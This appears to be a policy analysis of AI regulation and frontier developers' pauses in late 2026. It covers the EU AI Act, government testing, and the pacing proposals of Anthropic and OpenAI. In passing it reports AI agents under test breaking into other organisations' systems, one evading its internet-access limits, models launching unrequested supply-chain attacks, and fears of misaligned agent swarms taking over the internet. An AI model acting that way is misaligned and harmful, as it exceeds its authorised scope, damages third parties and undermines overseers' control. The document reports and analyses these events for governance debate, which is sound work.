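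The midterm elections of 3 November could not change federal law by December, because the new Congress doesn't sit until January. The binding deadline that autumn came from New York, whose RAISE Act requires developers to register from November and takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the elections, the federal administration's most visible legal effort on AI was its attempt to keep the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic in place.

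### Europe's new powers and Britain's cyberattack

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, using legal powers that Washington lacks. It can demand information, appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, order corrections and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. As a last resort, it can take a model off the European market.

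By the end of September, the Commission was not publicly known to have used these powers to fine a frontier developer or block its model. The unit responsible for AI safety had only about 40 people, and the Commission had appointed the Act's panel of 60 scientific advisers only in June. A team this small can still put pressure on a large company if it chooses its cases well, but it can't examine every model that a dozen developers release.

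The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the European market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the incident. European governments had written the rules mainly for products, and in 2024 few of them expected a model to attack another company before its release. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said lawmakers could not have imagined what AI can do now.

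On 4 September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, met senior officials near Brussels to discuss the coming year. They considered whether to tighten the rules and whether doing so would be economically and geopolitically damaging if other countries didn't follow, but reached no final conclusion. Less than three weeks later von der Leyen signed the call for all countries to make testing compulsory.

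Britain has an experienced testing institute but no comparable law. In September a government update on AI listed no bill on frontier models, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. That month Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he hoped to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, though Britain had not signed the 21-country statement.

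In November a cyberattack, apparently aided by AI, forced the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Mint quoted Burnham as saying that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". The attack made the case for regulation more urgent, but it shows little about what the regulation should contain. Testing before release would have helped only if the attackers had used a model the tests covered. A British regulator could have done nothing if they had used an open-weight model already on their own computers.

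### What officials could find out for themselves

Some governments had much better access to AI models in 2026 than in 2024, when Britain's institute was still struggling to get models before their release. In September The Next Web reported that the institute had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra carried out an unrequested software supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result reflected badly on OpenAI, so the institute was evidently doing more than repeating what the company had told it. But the public did not learn the result until 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI had begun releasing Astra.

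The institute could run that test only because OpenAI supplied the model and turned off the filters. CAISI likewise depended on OpenAI's staff to explain GPT-5.6. The companies also have far more money for testing. At a rental price of $2 an hour, OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have cost $1.4 million, a seventh of what Congress allowed the American institute for its first year. Officials can check a developer's claims about a model it has handed over, but they are much less likely to discover a model it hasn't mentioned.

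The US government therefore gained the power to stop a release before it was able to judge one well. Within a month it held back two of the strongest models, one by an order it never publicly explained and the other by a request based on tests it didn't publish. Darren Jones, a British member of parliament who worked on AI policy in the previous government, said that governments think in years rather than weeks or months. The events of June show that a government can act within days, but it is hard for it to learn enough in that time to act well.

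Fear of falling behind weakened some of what governments asked for. Commission officials explicitly weighed that fear, and the EU had already postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI amid worries about competitiveness. Trump argued that regulation would give ground to China, and told the United Nations in September that the United States would reject any global scheme to control AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who advises the EU on AI, said that people wrongly assume there are adults in the room on this subject.

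The same fear made Washington stricter about who could use the models. Officials wanted to examine GPT-5.6 early because they worried that China and Russia would exploit American AI for spying or military operations. The Fable 5 order applied only to foreigners. A government that sees AI as a race will readily restrict access to its best models, because that hurts its rivals, but it will be much less willing to slow the models' development at home, even when the danger comes from the model itself.

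## Developers slow down while still competing, July to December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI agents under test had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the disclosures from 21 July to 18 September 2026. Anthropic found three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google's three cases went back to May, but the company disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal had asked. All four companies held something back in the second half of the year while continuing to compete for customers.

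### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped the most:

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run of that kind | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | Safety work after the Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | No end date announced | Safety and security work |
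| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | Unauthorised behaviour in tests |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Alignment and security |
| Anthropic, autumn | The start of pre-training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security of model weights, and alignment |
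| Anthropic, autumn | General release of some new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | The filters weren't good enough |
| Anthropic, autumn | Full internal use of one frontier model | Not announced | More testing and better monitoring |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both pauses were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted the large run, so customers probably noticed little.

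OpenAI's September pause was much broader. The Press Trust of India reported that it followed a breach on 20 September, when an agent in training evaded the limits on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI later said the pause came at "a real competitive cost" but gave no figure.

The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to estimate. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about the model, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks later than an October release of GPT-6.1 would have been. It lost whatever the upgrade would have earned in that time. But releasing GPT-6.1 might have lost it customers, since few businesses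 want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but restricted access to it at first, a milder step than stopping training. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported that he said this in mid-September while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

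### The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay

Over the summer more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Unlike most signatories of the 2023 letter, which had asked for work to stop, they worked for the companies that would have to slow down. But they asked only for the means to slow down, so a developer could support the letter without delaying its own work.

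The letter left open how a government might pace anything. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written within about a week of the letter, suggests four rules:

- Companies could make no improvements to frontier models for a time. One way to enforce this would be to make them use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies could spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave about 5% for making models more capable.
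- Companies could use AI models in AI research only if those models had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Each company could run only a limited risk of an existential catastrophe, for example 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors with access to its work.

The second rule's publication requirement discourages cheating. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but a company that disguised capability research as safety research would have to give its discoveries to its competitors. The Project thinks the fourth rule would be the best if it worked, because it would slow companies down only when they were doing something dangerous. It concedes that 1% a month is an enormous risk to permit, that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use the rule to punish a company it disliked. The Pentagon's dispute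 with Anthropic makes that last concern plausible.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. In 2023, he had thought that slowing down made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Those models couldn't seriously deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for these dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models did misbehave, and developers could learn from them.

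He had changed his mind about the pace for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that in six to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet. He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they had. It did not mean halting training.

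Evaluators came first in his three steps because no developer can rely on a rival's promise to go slowly without a way to check it. He wanted them to work inside each company, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks, and to report incidents and examine training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the essay and that Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Supporting the other two steps, coordination among democracies and then with China, required no action from them, since neither step could begin without governments or rivals.

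### Anthropic moves its training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had gone further by itself, moving the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

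Several outlets misreported this as a delayed release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to the model's public launch, and the headline of HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) gave January as the new Claude's release date. Pre-training is only the first stage of making a model, so a model that starts pre-training in January will reach customers later.

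The confusion is understandable, because Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of some other models and limited its staff's use of one. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* distinguished these two measures from the delayed training run, and added that smaller research projects were continuing. Holding back a finished model protects the public from misuse now but needn't slow research, whereas delaying a training run postpones the next increase in capability, at least for Anthropic.

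Anthropic used the time partly to move employees to safety and security projects. Mathur reported that it had already transferred dozens of technical employees and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people would be around 2% of the company, though a larger share of those who train models.

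Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is less substantial compared with the acceleration that worried him. METR, whose researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. If Anthropic lost six weeks of progress in a year, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as it used to. METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to three times, and even at 1.3 Anthropic would still be slightly faster than before.

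Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait doesn't apply to work on security, alignment and safety once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

If research became so fast that each model could produce its successor almost immediately, a 14-day wait would allow a chain of at most 26 models a year, each helping to build the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six, and the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would usually allow one. Anthropic's 14-day wait hardly slows anything today, because frontier models take much longer than two weeks to develop and researchers can use the previous model while they wait. It would matter if development sped up enormously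 and Anthropic still kept to it.

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Their concern differs from the usual worry about badly aligned AI because better alignment alone would not remove the danger.

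Under their second, more practical principle, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before taking a model past each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that it could monitor the model, since models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. Altman and Brockman would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki had used to report OpenAI's progress. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to Pachocki's essay of 22 November.

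Perplexity's advantage for this purpose is that a developer can forecast it before training. But OpenAI's scores come from its own dataset, so rivals would need to agree on a common set of hidden text. A model that had seen some of that text would get a misleadingly good score. Reinforcement learning can also give a model new abilities without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would use other evaluations too, which helps, but the more those evaluations count, the more developers will disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

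The two companies' plans differ most on enforcement:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules would limit | Training or deploying stronger models without matching safeguards, and using new models to build successors | Progress past capability thresholds without safeguards, and eventually how far AI surpasses people |
| Most specific number | A wait of 60 to 90 days | None |
| Who would check | Government agencies or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside each company | Not specified |
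| Who could stop a model | A regulator, by law | Not specified |
| How rivals come in | The law would bind every frontier developer in the United States | Developers would work out common standards together |

Amodei considered two ways to slow development by law. A government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or block models that reach certain thresholds without better safeguards. He preferred blocking models, because that would give companies an incentive to improve their safeguards. This approach is close to OpenAI's second principle, so the companies agree more than their different wording suggests. Amodei also wanted regulators to be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally. This would cover research that rules on releases miss.

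Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI made important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and gave the September pause as an example. Fudenberg and Koh found that in this situation, restraint can break down even between firms that would both prefer it. Anthropic's proposed solution is evaluators and a law, while OpenAI proposed shared standards in November. However, companies can agree on a standard and still not know whether the others are meeting it.

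Altman called his proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. This commitment binds OpenAI only once the company decides that the condition has been met, as does the promise in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival.

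### New models and a stock-market listing

Neither company stopped launching products. Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." On 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol within minutes of each other. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

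That is consistent with Amodei's definition, but Anthropic also had an unusually strong reason to keep selling, because it was preparing to list its shares. It listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. In a draft of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

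Anthropic's prospectus showed that more than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter had come from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Quarterly growth had slowed from 145% to 45%, and Anthropic had cut the price of Opus by 20%. It had committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, regardless of its sales. One contract, with SpaceXAI, would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of the year, about $2.7 billion, though the average rose to about $5.6 billion in the third quarter.

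As Yeni Şafak reported, Anthropic warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than its rivals' if those rivals didn't take the same precautions. It also warned that its models might improve too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. The warnings show that Anthropic's managers saw a conflict between caution and growth, but not how likely they thought either outcome was, because a prospectus has to list whatever might go wrong.

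The new shareholders can't easily settle that conflict in favour of growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi explains that the founders collectively hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so investors can't order Amodei to hurry. They can sell, however, and a lower share price would make it harder to pay for computing power and keep employees who own stock. Zvi also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not pace itself alone beyond giving evaluators access, and that its business plan relied on AI improving AI. Anthropic's training delay partly contradicts the first conclusion but not the second, and relying on AI to improve AI is in tension with a proposal for a legal speed limit on that process.

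ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay. The delay evidently didn't frighten investors, but the rise is poor evidence that they welcomed it, because MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at that day's close and funds that track those indexes had to buy them. Investors had also been able to read about the delay since October.

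### A barrier to smaller competitors?

Zuckerberg told developers to police themselves without anyone's permission or a "cartel", according to Freedom Bunker. Agreements between competitors to produce less, or to produce later, can indeed harm customers and are suspect under competition law. A law that sets the pace avoids this problem because companies don't need a private agreement. Meta's own delay shows that a company can restrain itself, but outsiders cannot know when it will do so again.

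Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that rules only companies with "armies of lawyers" can afford would let today's leaders keep new competitors out. He also thought Amodei had said nothing about keeping the regulator honest. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, makes a narrower version of the first objection. Amodei's plan would cover only developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a new company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for testing and evaluators with far less money than Anthropic has.

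The waiting period, however, would mostly help newcomers. It applies to models that significantly advance the frontier, so a company wouldn't have to wait while it was still catching up. The leaders would lose up to 90 days of their best model's help with research, while the companies behind them continued their work. Some of Amodei's critics accused Anthropic of the opposite, wanting the law to hold back competitors that were ahead of it. The fixed costs of compliance are a better reason to think the law would be a barrier to newcomers, and a government could reduce those costs by paying for smaller developers' tests.

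Le Pogam's point about the regulator is harder to answer. In June officials had taken Fable 5 off the market without publishing their evidence, and Amodei now proposed letting regulators block training as well. Published criteria and court appeals would reduce the risk of abuse, but would also slow decisions that might be urgent.

Critics also questioned whether Anthropic wanted the strict law Amodei described. In October, according to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the provision on state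 rules, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic may have drafted the weaker bill because it had a better chance of passing, or it may have wanted a lenient law despite calling for a strict one in public. Amodei hasn't yet named a bill that contains his speed limit.

People who want AI to slow down more had other complaints. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports all of the legislation's first aims but doubts that risk reports and audits would be hard for a determined company to evade. He also thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators all the access an employee has, because both want to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic gave METR access for its November report, for example, and allowed it to publish an alarming estimate, but redacted most of the evidence that METR considered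 most informative.

David Sacks argued that if Amodei really believed frontier AI could end humanity, he shouldn't be running Anthropic. Amodei replies that the danger depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company improves how its rivals build it. He says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Whether Anthropic does more good than harm by competing depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

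### What the slowdowns cost, and why they happened

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is among the best examples of a costly signal in these months. OpenAI gave up a planned product, and the public first heard of the decision from a newspaper report, so the company doesn't seem to have made it for publicity. The signal is somewhat weaker because OpenAI also had a commercial reason to avoid an unreliable product.

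Anthropic's training delay probably hurt the company more, but it is harder to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. But the company told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off pre-training for more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the delay was very likely real. The reasons for it are less certain. For example, Anthropic expected to have all the computing capacity from its SpaceXAI contract in December, which would make January a convenient time to start. There is no evidence that it was waiting for those chips, but an evaluator could say whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November.

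The 14-day wait does little harm to Anthropic, at least for now, and the company can abandon it by declaring the experiment over. Publishing perplexity scores puts OpenAI at a slight disadvantage, because rivals learn how good its unreleased models are. Employing outside evaluators constrains a company more than either measure, since expelling them would make it look as if it had something to hide. Anthropic now works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

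Bringing in the evaluators is also the only one of these steps that a leading rival clearly matched. OpenAI promised to do the same within days of Amodei's first essay, and the White House Accord later encouraged outside auditing across the industry. No rival is publicly known to have delayed a training run in response to Anthropic's delay, and OpenAI had paused a training run of its own in September for other reasons. Only a few days had passed by early December, so a rival could still match the delay. But Anthropic had disclosed it in October, and Google and OpenAI both released new models in the following weeks.

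In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, suggested that developers might be slowing down to shut out competitors, to save money before going public, because they were short of computing power, or because they were frightened by what their models were doing. The timing makes fear the more likely reason for the steps taken in August and September. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training soon after their own agents had broken into other organisations, and OpenAI stopped again after another breach. Saving money is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic, which had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June.

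The prospect of regulation gave companies another motive. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that harmed Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in its rivals' caution as well as its own. After the midterm elections, Democrats were preparing to take over the House of Representatives, and their leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority. This may explain why Amodei set out principles for a law in late November, but it explains the training delay less well, because Anthropic had decided on the delay before the elections.

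The delay is also the best evidence of conviction, because Anthropic said that no incident had forced it and no law required it. But the conviction was not entirely separate from the incidents. Amodei had worried about AI for a decade, but in 2023 he opposed slowing down. He said he changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.
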